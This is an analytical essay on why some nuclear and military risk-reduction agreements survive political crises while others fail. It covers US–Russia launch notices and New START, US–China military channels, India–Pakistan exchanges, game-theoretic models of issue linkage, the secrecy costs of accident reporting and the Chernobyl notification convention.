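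Russia promised to respect New START's limits until the treaty expired, and to keep sending launch notices under the 1988 agreement. The second promise briefly looked doubtful in late March 2023, when Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said that all exchanges under New START had stopped, including warnings of missile tests. The next day he explained that the 1988 notices would continue (Isachenkov, *Russia pledges to continue missile test notices under Cold War-era deal*). Because the notices had their own agreement, Moscow could make a show of leaving the treaty and still send them. If New START had been their only legal basis, Moscow would have had to make a public exception for part of a treaty it was denouncing.

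The United States kept sending its New START notices unilaterally until June 2023, hoping to bring Russia back, and then stopped too. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep the numerical limits for at least another year. The Russian Foreign Ministry complained in its *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* (2026) that Washington never formally replied. The treaty ended on 5 February 2026, and the ministry said neither side was bound any longer. The next day, US under secretary Thomas DiNanno called the treaty flawed, partly because it left out China, in remarks carried with AFP's *Russia, US agreed that renewing nuclear talks necessary* (2026).

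### What still works in late 2026

The 1988 agreement on launch notices is the best documented of the surviving measures. On 5 March 2026, a day after the United States tested a Minuteman III missile, a reporter asked Ryabkov whether Washington had given warning. B92's *Moscow admits* (2026) reported that he answered that the agreement "is working". In August the United States and 40 other countries called on all states to give at least 24 hours' notice of missile and space launches. The Russian foreign ministry dismissed the appeal but said it already exchanged such notices with the United States, according to RT's *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026). The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* also describes both countries as fulfilling the agreement.

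Russia has even used the centers to warn of an attack. In November 2024 it fired a new intermediate-range missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. A Pentagon spokeswoman confirmed, in a briefing reposted by HygoNews, that the United States had received a short warning through nuclear risk reduction channels. Russia probably had no duty to give one, because the 1988 agreement covers only longer-range missiles. But the missile was a variant of an intercontinental design, and American sensors would have seen the launch within a minute or so, so Russia had a strong interest of its own in making sure that nobody in Washington mistook the target.

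The emergency lines are harder to judge from outside. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction*, updated on 19 November 2026, noted that Russian officials had restated their commitment to launch notices and to nuclear crisis communication. In 2023 Ryabkov said that both sides tested their channels periodically. Putin's spokesman said in November 2024 that the presidents' secure line existed but wasn't in use at the time. SITA's *Washington a Moskva obnovia vojenský dialóg na vysokej úrovni* reported that a deal announced within hours of New START's expiry would resume high-level talks between the two militaries, which had broken off in 2021.

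The 1971 and 1972 agreements also remain in force, but there is no public evidence that either has been in regular use since the invasion. At Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the American, Russian and Chinese leaders promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no timetable (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

| Measure | Depth | Shock | Outcome by late 2026 |
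|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline (1963) | Very shallow: staff a line | Wars of 1967 and 1973, Afghanistan, Ukraine | In being; little public evidence of recent use |
| Nuclear accidents agreement (1971) | Shallow on paper, deep when the accident is secret | False alarms of 1979 and 1983 | In force; neither alarm led to a known notice |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement (1972) | Fairly shallow: restrain crews, not fleets | 1973 war, airliner shootdown, Crimea, Ukraine | In force; no announced review since 2021 |
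| SALT II (1979) | Deep where it required dismantling | Afghanistan | Never ratified; main limits largely kept until 1986 |
| Risk reduction centers (1987) | Shallow: run an office and pass on notices | Attacks of 2001, Ukraine | In use |
| Launch notices (1988) | Shallow: announce tests a day ahead | Ukraine, suspension of New START | In use |
| Open Skies (1992) | Deep: admit flights over all territory | Disputes over access | United States left in 2020, Russia in 2021 |
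| Joint Data Exchange Center (2000) | Fairly deep: share early-warning data | Disputes over liability, missile defence and trust | Never opened |
| New START inspections and data (2010) | Deep: expose bases and forces | Pandemic, Ukraine | Halted in 2020 and 2023; ended in 2026 |
| New START limits (2010) | Deep only if a side wanted more weapons | Ukraine | Kept by declaration until the treaty expired |

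### How much the survivors prove

The measures in the table that lasted required little, and most of those that required a lot are gone, which fits the argument made by Downs and his colleagues. Launch notices are a good example, since a government testing a missile over the ocean normally warns ships and aircraft to keep away anyway. Sending much the same information to the rival takes very little extra effort.

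The surviving measures therefore provide little evidence for choosing between the first two views, because both predict that shallow measures will last. If a shallow measure had a 95% chance of surviving this history under the shared-danger view and a 90% chance under the strategic-goals view, five survivals out of five would favour the shared-danger view by only (0.95/0.90)⁵, or about 1.3 to 1. An undecided observer's confidence in that view would rise from 50% to 57%. Even this increase is too large, because the calculation treats the five outcomes as independent, although the same two governments made all the decisions.

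Fearon's warning about which agreements are available for study also applies to the 1987 centers. They survived without the broad crisis role that Nunn and Warner wanted, and nobody knows whether a center with that role would have lasted until 1990.

The cases that break the pattern are more useful. The New START notices involved fairly deep cooperation and continued through a year of war, which we would not expect under a strict version of the second view. The treaty's limits held for three years after Russia suspended its participation, although neither side could inspect the other. But Russia might not have wanted more deployed warheads during those years, in which case it gave up nothing by keeping to the limits. The Joint Data Exchange Center failed even though it had presidential backing and no invasion disrupted it. Open Skies had good procedures, but its two largest members, the United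 States and Russia, both left.

Design probably made a difference among measures with similar requirements. The 1971 agreement and the launch notices both require a government to send a short message about a dangerous event. Under the 1971 agreement, the sender judges whether the event is serious enough to report, while the launch notices cover every launch of a given type and go through an office that sends messages daily. Only the launch notices have a long record of use. However, a planned test is also much less embarrassing to report than an accident, so this comparison overstates the effect of design.

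The fall in incidents at sea after the 1972 agreement may also have had other causes. Governments tend to sign safety agreements after an unusually high number of incidents, and the number is then likely to fall even without an agreement. Relations were improving in 1972. Richard Nixon was in Moscow for a summit when the navies signed, and captains on both sides may have behaved better because their governments wanted them to. The Soviet navy was gaining experience of working far from home, which should have made its crews safer.

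Better relations can't fully explain the decline, because the figure of about 40 incidents is from 1982–83, when relations were terrible. By then the Soviet fleet also spent far more time in distant waters than it had in the mid-1960s, so the two navies had more chances to collide. If encounters had risen by half while incidents fell from 100 to 40, the risk per encounter would have fallen by 73%.

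Incidents outside the agreement's reach also suggest that its rules helped. The rules apply on the high seas and do little about submerged submarines. In February 1988 Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships that had entered Soviet territorial waters in the Black Sea to assert a right of passage, and the two governments then had to negotiate a separate understanding on that right. American and Russian submarines collided in 1992 and again in 1993, after the Cold War had ended. If friendlier politics alone had made the seas safer, submarine collisions should have become rarer too. But submarines stay hidden on purpose, and their crews often cannot see whom they are about to hit, so even good rules might have done little to prevent these collisions.

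## What happens when cooperation is used as leverage

Carter shelved SALT II because of Afghanistan, and Putin suspended New START largely because of Ukraine. In both cases a government stopped cooperating on weapons in response to something its rival had done elsewhere. Linking issues this way can strengthen a weak measure, but it also exposes the measure to unrelated disputes.

### Nixon and Kissinger's version

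Richard Nixon set out the idea of using cooperation as leverage in a letter to his defence secretary, Melvin Laird, on 4 February 1969, two weeks after taking office (Office of the Historian, *Foreign Relations, 1969-1976, Volume I, Foundations of Foreign Policy*). He wrote that confrontation in one place and real cooperation in another "cannot long be sustained simultaneously". The Johnson administration had tried to keep conflicts elsewhere from affecting its agreements with Moscow. Nixon thought this might be sound for practical matters such as scientific exchanges, but not for the crucial issues. He wanted the timing of talks on strategic weapons to depend partly on progress in the Middle East and in the Paris talks on Vietnam.

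Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, gave reporters a fuller argument two days later. He had taken part in discussions with the arms control thinkers who held that rivals could negotiate on weapons whatever the state of politics. He now said that ten years of such negotiation had brought some successes, but that arms and tension had both increased. He said political relations had caused many dangerous incidents, and he found it hard to name one caused by the balance of arms. He feared that arms control could become a "safety valve" that made it safer to continue political conflict.

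Limited safety cooperation is meant to make a continuing conflict safer, so Kissinger's objection applies to all of it. The strength of that objection, like that of the Chinese complaint about seat belts, depends on how much bolder a side becomes once it is safer.

Nixon was less strict in private than his letter suggests. He told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that agreement on one issue didn't have to wait for others to be settled, though progress in one area was bound to influence the rest, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on their first meeting. An American diplomat who was present thought the Soviets were uneasy about what linkage meant. Vagueness can help in bargaining, but it weakens deterrence, because a threat works best when the other side knows what will trigger it.

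Vietnam was the main test. According to the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1969-1976, Volume I*, Nixon and Kissinger told Dobrynin in October 1969 that Washington might do "something dramatic" for relations if Moscow helped bring about an acceptable peace. In March 1972, less than two months before a planned summit in Moscow, North Vietnam launched an offensive, largely with Soviet supplies. Nixon and Kissinger decided to threaten to cancel the summit. The National Security Archive notes that Dobrynin wrongly expected the same summit to keep Nixon from taking major military action against Hanoi.

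In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union each tried to use the other's wish for a summit as leverage over Vietnam, but both wanted the summit enough to hold it anyway. Nixon mined the port of Haiphong in May, and Brezhnev still received him in Moscow two weeks later. The two governments signed SALT I, the first agreement limiting strategic arms, and the Incidents at Sea Agreement. North Vietnam's offensive and the American bombing both continued.

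Nixon and Kissinger didn't withhold the narrowest safety measures as leverage. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the nuclear accidents agreement and the hotline upgrade in September 1971, while the Vietnam War was still going on.

### How linkage can rescue a measure

Game theory supports linkage more strongly than the record in Vietnam does. In the earlier example, the exchange of burdensome warnings, with T = 8, R = 4 and P = 0, needs a discount factor of at least 0.5 by itself. If the same two governments also have a trade bargain with T = 12, R = 10 and P = 0, that bargain needs a discount factor of only (12 − 10)/(12 − 0), or about 0.17.

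If two rivals decide that a breach of either agreement will end both, a rival that cheats might as well break both at once, since the punishment is the same. The payoffs from the two agreements therefore add up.

| | T | R | P | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety measure alone | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Trade bargain alone | 12 | 10 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Both, tied together | 20 | 14 | 0 | 0.3 |

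A government with a discount factor of 0.4 would break the safety measure if it stood alone, but will keep the pair.

Spagnolo (2001), in *Issue Linkage, Credible Delegation, and Policy Cooperation*, explains this through "slack enforcing power", the expected loss from punishment minus the expected gain from cheating. At a discount factor of 0.4, a government that breaks the trade bargain gains 2 and loses 10 × 0.4/0.6, or about 6.7, a surplus of 4.7. If it breaks the safety measure, it gains 4 and loses only 2.7, a shortfall of 1.3. Linkage uses the surplus on trade to cover the shortfall on safety. In Spagnolo's simplest case, the best arrangement is a single agreement covering everything.

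He also found a case in which linkage does harm. A government sometimes gains more by cheating on two issues at once than by cheating on each separately, as it might if it cut a hotline just as it moved its troops. Handing the two issues to independent agencies could make such a double breach harder, so linkage may weaken cooperation if it prevents that delegation. *Linkage Politics* (Lohmann 1997) likewise gives conditions under which governments do better to separate domestic issues from international ones.

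### Why linked cooperation is brittle

McGinnis (1986), in *Issue Linkage and the Evolution of International Cooperation*, proved that linking issues can make cooperation rational where it would fail if each issue were handled separately. He warned that such cooperation is "often very brittle", because adding or removing an issue may end it and small changes in the payoffs can matter a lot.

If the trade bargain ends for any reason, the government with a discount factor of 0.4 will also abandon the safety measure, which needs a discount factor of at least 0.5 on its own. Adding an issue can be just as damaging. If the two sides link a third bargain with T = 30, R = 10 and P = 0, the combined deal needs a discount factor of at least (50 − 24)/50 = 0.52, so the government breaks all three bargains, including the two it had been keeping.

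A modest fall in the value of trade would also break the linked pair. If R on trade slips from 10 to 7.5, the trade bargain would still hold alone, because it needs only 0.375. But the linked pair now needs (20 − 11.5)/20 = 0.425, so linkage ends a trade bargain that would have survived without it.

Tying a safety measure to a trade bargain also exposes it to outside shocks that end the bargain. Suppose that events such as an election or a scandal end the trade bargain in 20% of years and the safety measure in 5%. Alone, the safety measure lasts an average of 1/0.05 = 20 years. If the end of either ends both, the probability that both survive a given year is 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76, and the safety measure lasts an average of 1/0.24, or about 4 years.

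Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how patient the governments are. The table below gives the total discounted value of each bargain to one government, allowing for the shocks.

| Value of next year compared with this year | Kept apart | Tied together |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 15.6 (trade only) | 21.3 |
| 0.9 | 63.3 | 44.3 |

The impatient government gains from linkage because it couldn't have kept the safety measure otherwise. The patient one could have kept both the safety measure and trade cooperation anyway, so linkage only exposes it to the extra shocks. With these numbers, linkage helps only governments that value next year at between about 0.39 and 0.53 of this year. Below 0.39, linkage causes trade cooperation to fail along with safety cooperation.

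A one-way link, in which a breach of the safety measure would end trade but a trade dispute would not affect the safety measure, would suit patient governments better. Rivals seldom manage this, because the angrier side decides which cooperation to stop.

These calculations assume that both governments have agreed on the link and use it to punish breaches. In *The Politics of Linkage*, the political scientist Arthur Stein distinguishes mutual linkage from linkage that one state coerces or induces by threat. A state that halts a safety measure over an unrelated dispute is making or carrying out a threat, even though its rival may have fully complied with the measure. Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane wrote in *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy* that whether reciprocity works depends on how issues are linked. A government has less reason to report honestly if its rival may withhold warnings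 even when it does.

There is little evidence on how linkage performs in practice. Poast (2013), in *Issue linkage and international cooperation*, noted that no direct and systematic evidence supported the claims that linkage helps states reach agreements and stay committed to them. Alliances offer some indirect support, since buffer states whose alliances included trade terms suffered fewer invasions and fewer betrayals by their partners than buffer states in other alliances. But this may not apply to rivals, who, unlike allies, usually don't want each other to succeed.

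### American and Chinese military channels

Washington was the first to use these channels as leverage. It suspended military contacts with China in 1989 after the Tiananmen crackdown, and the Clinton administration renewed them in 1993 (Kan, *U.S.-China Military Contacts*, 2013). In January 1998 the two defence ministries signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which provided for regular meetings on safety at sea and in the air but had none of the detailed rules of the US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement.

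On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 reconnaissance plane about 70 miles off the island of Hainan. The fighter's pilot died, and the damaged EP-3 landed at a Chinese airfield. The Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* (2001) reports that China did not notify the United States, and announced the collision about 13 hours later. Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, said China at first did not respond when American officials tried to make high-level contact. An American general first saw the crew on the night of 3 April, and China held all 24 of them for 11 days.

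The maritime agreement survived its first crisis but did little to help manage it. American officials had complained about dangerous flying by Chinese pilots months earlier, so Beijing already knew of the problem. The Pentagon mentioned the agreement on 5 April, but only as a possible basis for discussing the collision. In mid-September the two sides held a two-day meeting under the agreement in Guam and promised to keep consulting, according to China Daily's *China-US MMCA meeting concludes in Guam* (2001).

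China later adopted the American practice. It froze military exchanges in January 2010 over an arms sale to Taiwan, and the US defence secretary didn't visit Beijing until a year later. China made its broadest cut after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. Beijing held military exercises around the island, and three days after her arrival it published eight further countermeasures. OPB's *China halts climate and military dialogue with US over Pelosi’s Taiwan visit* (2022) reported that Beijing's purpose was to punish Washington for allowing the visit.

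In *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended cooperation in five other fields, from climate to drugs. The table shows how long the best-documented items took to resume.

| What China stopped on 5 August 2022 | What restarted it | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Climate talks | The presidents' meeting in Bali, November 2022 | About 3 months |
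| Defence policy talks | Meeting in Washington, January 2024 | About 17 months |
| Counternarcotics work | Working group in Beijing, January 2024 | About 18 months |
| Maritime safety meetings | Meeting in Honolulu, April 2024 | About 20 months |
| Talks between theatre commanders | Video call, September 2024 | About 25 months |

Beijing left some arrangements alone. The 1998 agreement remained in place, since only its meetings had stopped. The ministry's list did not mention the defence ministries' telephone link, set up in 2008, or the 2014 memorandums on encounters between forces and on notice of major military activities. OPB reported that talks between heads of the defence departments would stop, but the list doesn't mention them, and the two defence ministers met in Cambodia that November.

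A crisis line is of little use if one side refuses to talk. On 4 February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The Pentagon immediately asked for a secure call between Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin and his counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China refused, although the channel was in force and both governments had built it for such moments. China's defence ministry later said the shootdown had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

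The next obstacle was the status of Li Shangfu, who became China's defence minister in March 2023 while still under American sanctions imposed in 2018 over purchases of Russian weapons. Beijing declined a formal meeting between him and Austin in Singapore that June, citing the sanctions, which Washington did not lift. China removed Li in October for its own reasons, and this ended the dispute without a concession from either government.

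On 15 November 2023, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met near San Francisco and agreed to restore high-level military communication, defence policy talks, maritime meetings and calls between theatre commanders. They also agreed to resume counter-narcotics cooperation, and the United States then removed a Chinese police forensic institute from its trade blacklist, as China had demanded. The United States announced no comparable concession for the military channels.

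Using cooperation as leverage therefore brought China a visible gain on drugs and a doubtful one on Taiwan. Kevin McCarthy, Pelosi's successor as Speaker, met Taiwan's president in California in April 2023 instead of travelling to Taipei. Beijing could count that as a success, but China's military exercises around Taiwan probably influenced everyone involved more than the loss of some meetings did.

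The effect on safety is also hard to establish. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years from autumn 2021, more than in the decade before. But the count starts almost a year before Pelosi's trip, so the cancelled meetings can't have caused the rise. American officials said such intercepts became much rarer around the November summit, before the maritime meetings had resumed. Chinese pilots seem to have been following orders, which their superiors could change without any meeting with the Americans.

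In July 2024 China stopped a different channel, again over arms sales to Taiwan. It called off discussion of a second round of arms-control talks with the United States. The first round, held in Washington in November 2023, had been the two countries' first arms-control talks in about five years. This time China left the newly restored military channels open, and the theatre commanders held their call that September. Two weeks later China fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific. The Pentagon confirmed that it had received some advance notice, though China had no agreement with the United States that required it to give any.

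### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan signed an agreement in December 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations. Under it, they have exchanged lists every January since 1992 giving the locations of reactors, fuel plants and similar sites. The first lists may have been incomplete, since each side reportedly left out an enrichment plant. The exchange on 1 January 2026 was the 35th in a row.

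India and Pakistan have kept exchanging lists of their nuclear installations through serious crises. In December 2001 gunmen attacked the Indian parliament, and India began to mobilise its army along the border. The two governments exchanged lists on schedule less than three weeks after the attack. They did so again five weeks after the Mumbai attacks of November 2008.

The Indus Waters Treaty had an even longer record. India and Pakistan signed it in 1960, with the World Bank as broker. It gives India the use of three eastern rivers and Pakistan most of the water from three western rivers, which flow through Indian-held territory before reaching Pakistan. India may use the western rivers for purposes such as hydropower, but the treaty limits how much water it can store. The treaty outlasted wars in 1965, 1971 and 1999.

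On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. The next day India placed the Indus Waters Treaty "in abeyance" until Pakistan credibly gave up support for cross-border terrorism, although the treaty has no clause allowing this. India also closed the main land crossing and expelled Pakistani military attachés. Pakistan shut its airspace to Indian airlines, halted trade and claimed a right to suspend every bilateral agreement with India.

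That claim also covered the agreement on nuclear installations. The two countries then fought for four days in May with missiles and drones, and arranged the ceasefire over the hotline between their directors of military operations. India's air force denied having hit Kirana Hills, a site associated with Pakistan's nuclear programme. Eight months later, both governments exchanged their lists as usual, while the water treaty was still in abeyance.

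India had good reasons to use the rivers as leverage. Most of Pakistan's irrigated farmland depends on the Indus system, while India, being upstream, needs nothing comparable in return. It can therefore stop sharing data on river flows and stop attending meetings without losing much. India had also been asking to renegotiate the treaty since 2023, so the suspension served an aim it had before the attack. Threatening Pakistan's water also impressed voters at home. India lacks the dams to hold back much of the flow, so for now the suspension has caused more fear in Pakistan than loss of water.

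The nuclear list would have been useless as leverage because reactors don't move, so Pakistan already knows from earlier lists nearly everything India could withhold. India would also lose as much as Pakistan. A refusal might even look like preparation for an attack on a reactor, which neither government wants the other to suspect. The exchange therefore survives partly because each year's list is worth so little, which supports Downs and his colleagues' argument about shallow agreements.

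Other explanations for the exchange's survival are weaker. The exchange went ahead in January 2002 in the middle of a mobilisation, so it probably did not survive this time just because India announced the abeyance in April, eight months before the next lists were due. The lists also attract less public attention than the rivers, which probably helps, although newspapers in both countries report the exchange every New Year.

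The water treaty is a limited comparison because it divides a resource and isn't a safety measure in the sense used here. Its suspension is better evidence of how a government chooses what to use as leverage than of how long safety measures last. One part of the treaty did concern safety, since India used to pass on flood data through the treaty's commission. In August 2025, with the treaty in abeyance, India still warned Pakistan of a flood on the Tawi river, but it did so through its diplomats in Islamabad and described the warning as a humanitarian gesture.

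### Which measures governments choose

A government that stops a measure to win a concession gives up whatever the measure was worth to it in the meantime. Suppose that is a a year, that the halt lasts n years, and that the concession is worth V and comes with probability p. The halt pays if

pV > na.

Suppose a government halts cooperation for 15 months to win a concession worth 20 units. If it was getting only 1 unit a year from some talks, it loses 1.25 units, so it needs a chance of success above 1.25/20, or about 6%. If it was getting 8 units a year from an exchange of accident warnings, it loses 10 units and needs a chance above 50%, which few foreign ministries could honestly claim.

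The chance that stopping cooperation will work as leverage depends on how much the rival minds. A government loses nothing by stopping talks that neither side values, but it also puts no pressure on its rival. The obvious choice is to stop a measure that the rival values far more than the government does.

| Measure | Loss to the side that could stop it | Loss to its rival | Used as leverage? |
|---|---|---|---|
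| US–China maritime meetings, 2022 | Small for China | Larger for the United States | Yes |
| US–China counternarcotics work, 2022 | Small for China | Large for the United States | Yes |
| US–China arms-control talks, 2024 | Small for China | Larger for the United States | Yes |
| Notice of China's missile test, 2024 | A risk of being misread | A false alarm | No |
| India–Pakistan nuclear lists | Small | Small | No |
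| Indus Waters Treaty, 2025 | Small for India | Large for Pakistan | Yes |

It is somewhat circular to judge how much a government valued a measure by its willingness to stop it. But there is separate evidence in these cases. Pakistan depends on the Indus because of its geography, and American officials had been asking for more military talks with China for years before 2022, showing Beijing each time how much they wanted them. A government that wants a measure this much can hardly avoid revealing it, but it may do better to press for measures that its rival also needs.

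The Chinese cases fit the design view poorly. The maritime meetings had a narrow subject, a regular schedule and military officers to run them, yet they were among the first things China cancelled. A regular meeting is a convenient way for a government to show displeasure, because it can cancel or restore the meeting with a brief announcement. Leaving the work to officers didn't protect it either, since the foreign ministry announced the cancellation in the same list as a halt to climate talks. Cooperation that only involves sending notices or exchanging lists gives governments less opportunity to protest. These cases are probably not typical, however, because governments announce suspensions but often don't announce that they are still sending notices.

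The refused call in February 2023 doesn't fit the pattern so well, since refusing an emergency call should be dangerous for the side that refuses. By the time the Pentagon asked, the balloon was in the sea, and Beijing probably saw little risk of fighting and some advantage in leaving Washington uneasy. Refusing is harder when only the caller knows what has gone wrong, but Beijing knew at least as much about the balloon as the Americans did. In 2001, too, Washington couldn't get an answer about a plane and crew that China already held.

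## Whether a state can report accidents without giving away secrets

After the collision off Hainan, both governments knew that a plane was missing. When an accident happens inside a country's laboratory or missile base, only that country's government may know about it, and its rival depends on what that government chooses to say. A detailed report is easier to believe than a short one, but the rival also learns more from it about the sender's weaknesses.

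### The transparency–security trade-off

Arms control has the same problem. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states refuse unrestricted inspections because inspectors looking for forbidden weapons also see other things, such as how best to attack the base they are visiting. This is their explanation for why rivals seldom agree to limit arms, even though they could often negotiate the same settlement they reach by arming and save the money. The usual explanation is that each side fears secret cheating, but Coe and Vaynman point out that a state could remove this fear by letting inspectors go wherever they liked.

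In their model, one state could arm in secret while another watches it. A deal between them has to give the watching state a high enough chance of catching cheating to deter it (the transparency requirement), without revealing so much that the watching state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal (the security requirement).

A simplified example shows how the two requirements can conflict. Suppose a state that tries to build a secret weapon has a 20% chance of finishing it in each period. Trying costs 2, and success would be worth 40. The deal is worth 10 to this state, and it values the next period at 0.9 of this one. Its expected gain from trying is 0.9 × 0.2 × 40 − 2 = 5.2. If it finishes the weapon, everyone learns about it and the state loses the deal. If it fails, the monitors catch it with probability q, and it loses the deal then too. Its expected loss is therefore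 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8q) × 10, or 1.8 + 7.2q. Cheating stops being worthwhile once q reaches about 0.47.

The deal is worth 6 to the watching state. Suppose that state could gain 10q, where q is the level of monitoring, by breaking the deal and using the military secrets it had learned. It would then keep the deal only if q were at most 0.6, so any level between 0.47 and 0.6 would satisfy both states. If the inspected sites held more secrets and the gain were 30q, q could be no higher than 0.2. That is below the 0.47 minimum, so no level of monitoring would satisfy both states.

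If inspections revealed nothing except compliance, the two states could make a deal however tempting cheating was, because they could raise q as far as they needed. They also don't need inspections if satellites and spies alone raise q to 0.47.

### Evidence from three arms races

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing United Nations inspectors. American officials took the obstruction as proof that it was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein was protecting himself. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security, and he lived in the palaces that inspectors wanted to search. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. On captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request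 would endanger the regime.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but failed to agree on armies and air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could count them. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military work, and only inspectors could have told which kind they were doing. The British Admiralty opposed inspections in 1932 because some British stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which was tolerable only while other countries didn't know.

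American and Soviet negotiators had the same difficulty with medium-range missiles on mobile launchers, which satellites could easily miss. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised that it could not accept them at its own factories. The 1987 treaty allowed much more limited inspections. At one Soviet factory, for example, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the details of permitted missiles.

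Two earlier negotiations concerned missiles that satellites could see. A proposed freeze failed in 1964, while the SALT I talks led to an agreement in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the later success to better satellites, but those were only part of the reason. By then the superpowers had also started to put long-range missiles in underground silos, which made them easier to tell apart from space rockets.

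The theory would be hard to refute if scholars called the trade-off severe whenever talks failed. Coe and Vaynman reduce this danger by using archives to find out what officials feared at the time. But the same archives show that political leaders can change their minds about how severe the trade-off is. Gorbachev's government accepted inspections partly because it decided that Soviet generals were hiding waste and incompetence more than military secrets. This fits Jervis's claim that internal change in the Soviet Union made the later agreements possible. Vaynman has since given domestic politics a larger role. According to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, her 2026 book argues that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or by social unrest can make arms control possible.

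Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* adds that the problem of sharing information safely matters only once both governments are open to a deal. A government that doesn't want an incident channel can always cite secrecy as its reason.

### Technologies with many uses

The trade-off is worse for technologies whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, because an observer has to look more closely. It is also worse for technologies that armed forces and industry use widely, because an inspector sees more secrets.

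A nuclear energy programme is hard to tell apart from the early stages of a weapons programme, since the same plant can enrich uranium for either. But nuclear facilities are mostly separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so states can admit inspectors without exposing much else. Anti-satellite weapons were harder to control by the late 1970s, because a spacecraft that could repair a satellite could also wreck one, and both superpowers relied on satellites for many military and commercial purposes. Their talks on banning these weapons failed repeatedly. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a full ban, and that inspections might reveal too much.

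The same AI model can write software for a bank or for an army, and an inspector who examined it closely enough to tell which would learn how it works. This makes a treaty limiting what AI systems can do very hard to verify.

Rules about conduct are easier to verify, because a rival can observe what a system does outside the laboratory without examining the system itself. The same is true of a channel for reporting incidents, as long as its messages only describe what happened. If a rival asks why an accident happened, answering requires describing the system, which risks revealing secrets.

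### Short notices and full reports

A state can protect its secrets more easily by reporting an accident than by admitting inspectors, because it decides what the report includes. A full technical report is like the burdensome warning in the earlier example. It saves each side 8, but the sender loses 12, here in secrets. Suppose instead that the state sends a short notice giving only the time, the kind of event and an assurance that it was not an attack. Suppose also that this notice lowers the probability of a clash from 0.10 to 0.04, which saves each side 6, and that the sender loses 2.

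| | Short notice | Full report |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a clash afterwards | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Sender's net gain if the rival never reports | 4 | −4 |
| Each side's net gain if both always report one incident per period | 10 | 4 |

A government will send the short notice out of self-interest, but it will send the full report only if reciprocity gives it a reason to. Even two governments that would keep any promise do better with short notices, because the extra detail in a full report prevents losses of 4 across both governments but causes the sender a loss of 10.

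An agreement that requires full reports can therefore leave both sides less safe than one that requires less. If their discount factor is below 0.5, the minimum for full reporting, neither side reports anything and the risk stays at 0.10. A less demanding agreement reduces it to 0.04.

Sharing details of an accident often becomes less harmful with time. For example, an account of a security hole is much less dangerous after engineers have closed it. If sharing the extra detail three months later would do the sender only 1 unit of harm and would still prevent 1.5 units by helping the two sides interpret the next incident, the sender has reason to share it then.

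All this assumes that a short notice gives the rival most of what it needs. If the rival can't act on the notice, and sending it saves the sender less than 2, the sender has no reason of its own to send even a short one.

### Chernobyl and the convention of 1986

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986. On the morning of 28 April, radiation alarms went off at a Swedish nuclear plant more than 1,000 kilometres away, and Swedish diplomats began asking Moscow what had happened. That evening, nearly three days after the explosion, Soviet television announced in a few sentences that an accident had damaged a reactor and that people were receiving help.

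This short notice left out what neighbouring countries most needed to know, such as how much radioactive material had escaped and where it was going. The omission protected very little, because the cloud had already reached those countries.

The more important secret was a dangerous flaw in the reactor's design. Soviet specialists had known about it for years and had not properly warned the plant's operators. In August 1986 a Soviet delegation gave foreign experts in Vienna a long, detailed account of the accident. The delegation was frank about the operators' mistakes but much less so about the design, and an international group of experts revised the explanation in 1992. Moscow released information in roughly the order the example predicts, with the most damaging part last, although it sent the first notice far too late.

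States adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents five months after the Chernobyl explosion, and it came into force a month later. *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*, from the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, lists 136 parties.

The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (text from the Centre for International Law, 1986) requires a state to report an accident in two stages. It must first notify the countries at risk "forthwith" of the accident, its nature, its time and, where appropriate, its exact location. It must then promptly send any information it has that would help them limit the harm, such as the quantity of radioactive material, the weather and the steps it is taking outside the site. It has to explain the cause only as far as is relevant to the release across the border, and it can mark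 this second set of information as confidential. Every member also names a contact point that is staffed around the clock.

The convention requires a state to report an accident only if radioactive material escapes or is likely to, and has crossed or may cross a border in a quantity that could matter for another country's safety. States need not report a near miss that releases nothing. The convention covers "any nuclear reactor wherever located", which includes reactors on submarines, but its list of facilities and activities does not mention nuclear weapons. A separate article says states "may" report other accidents. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China all declared that they would use this article to report accidents with nuclear weapons, though these declarations are weaker than a duty to report.

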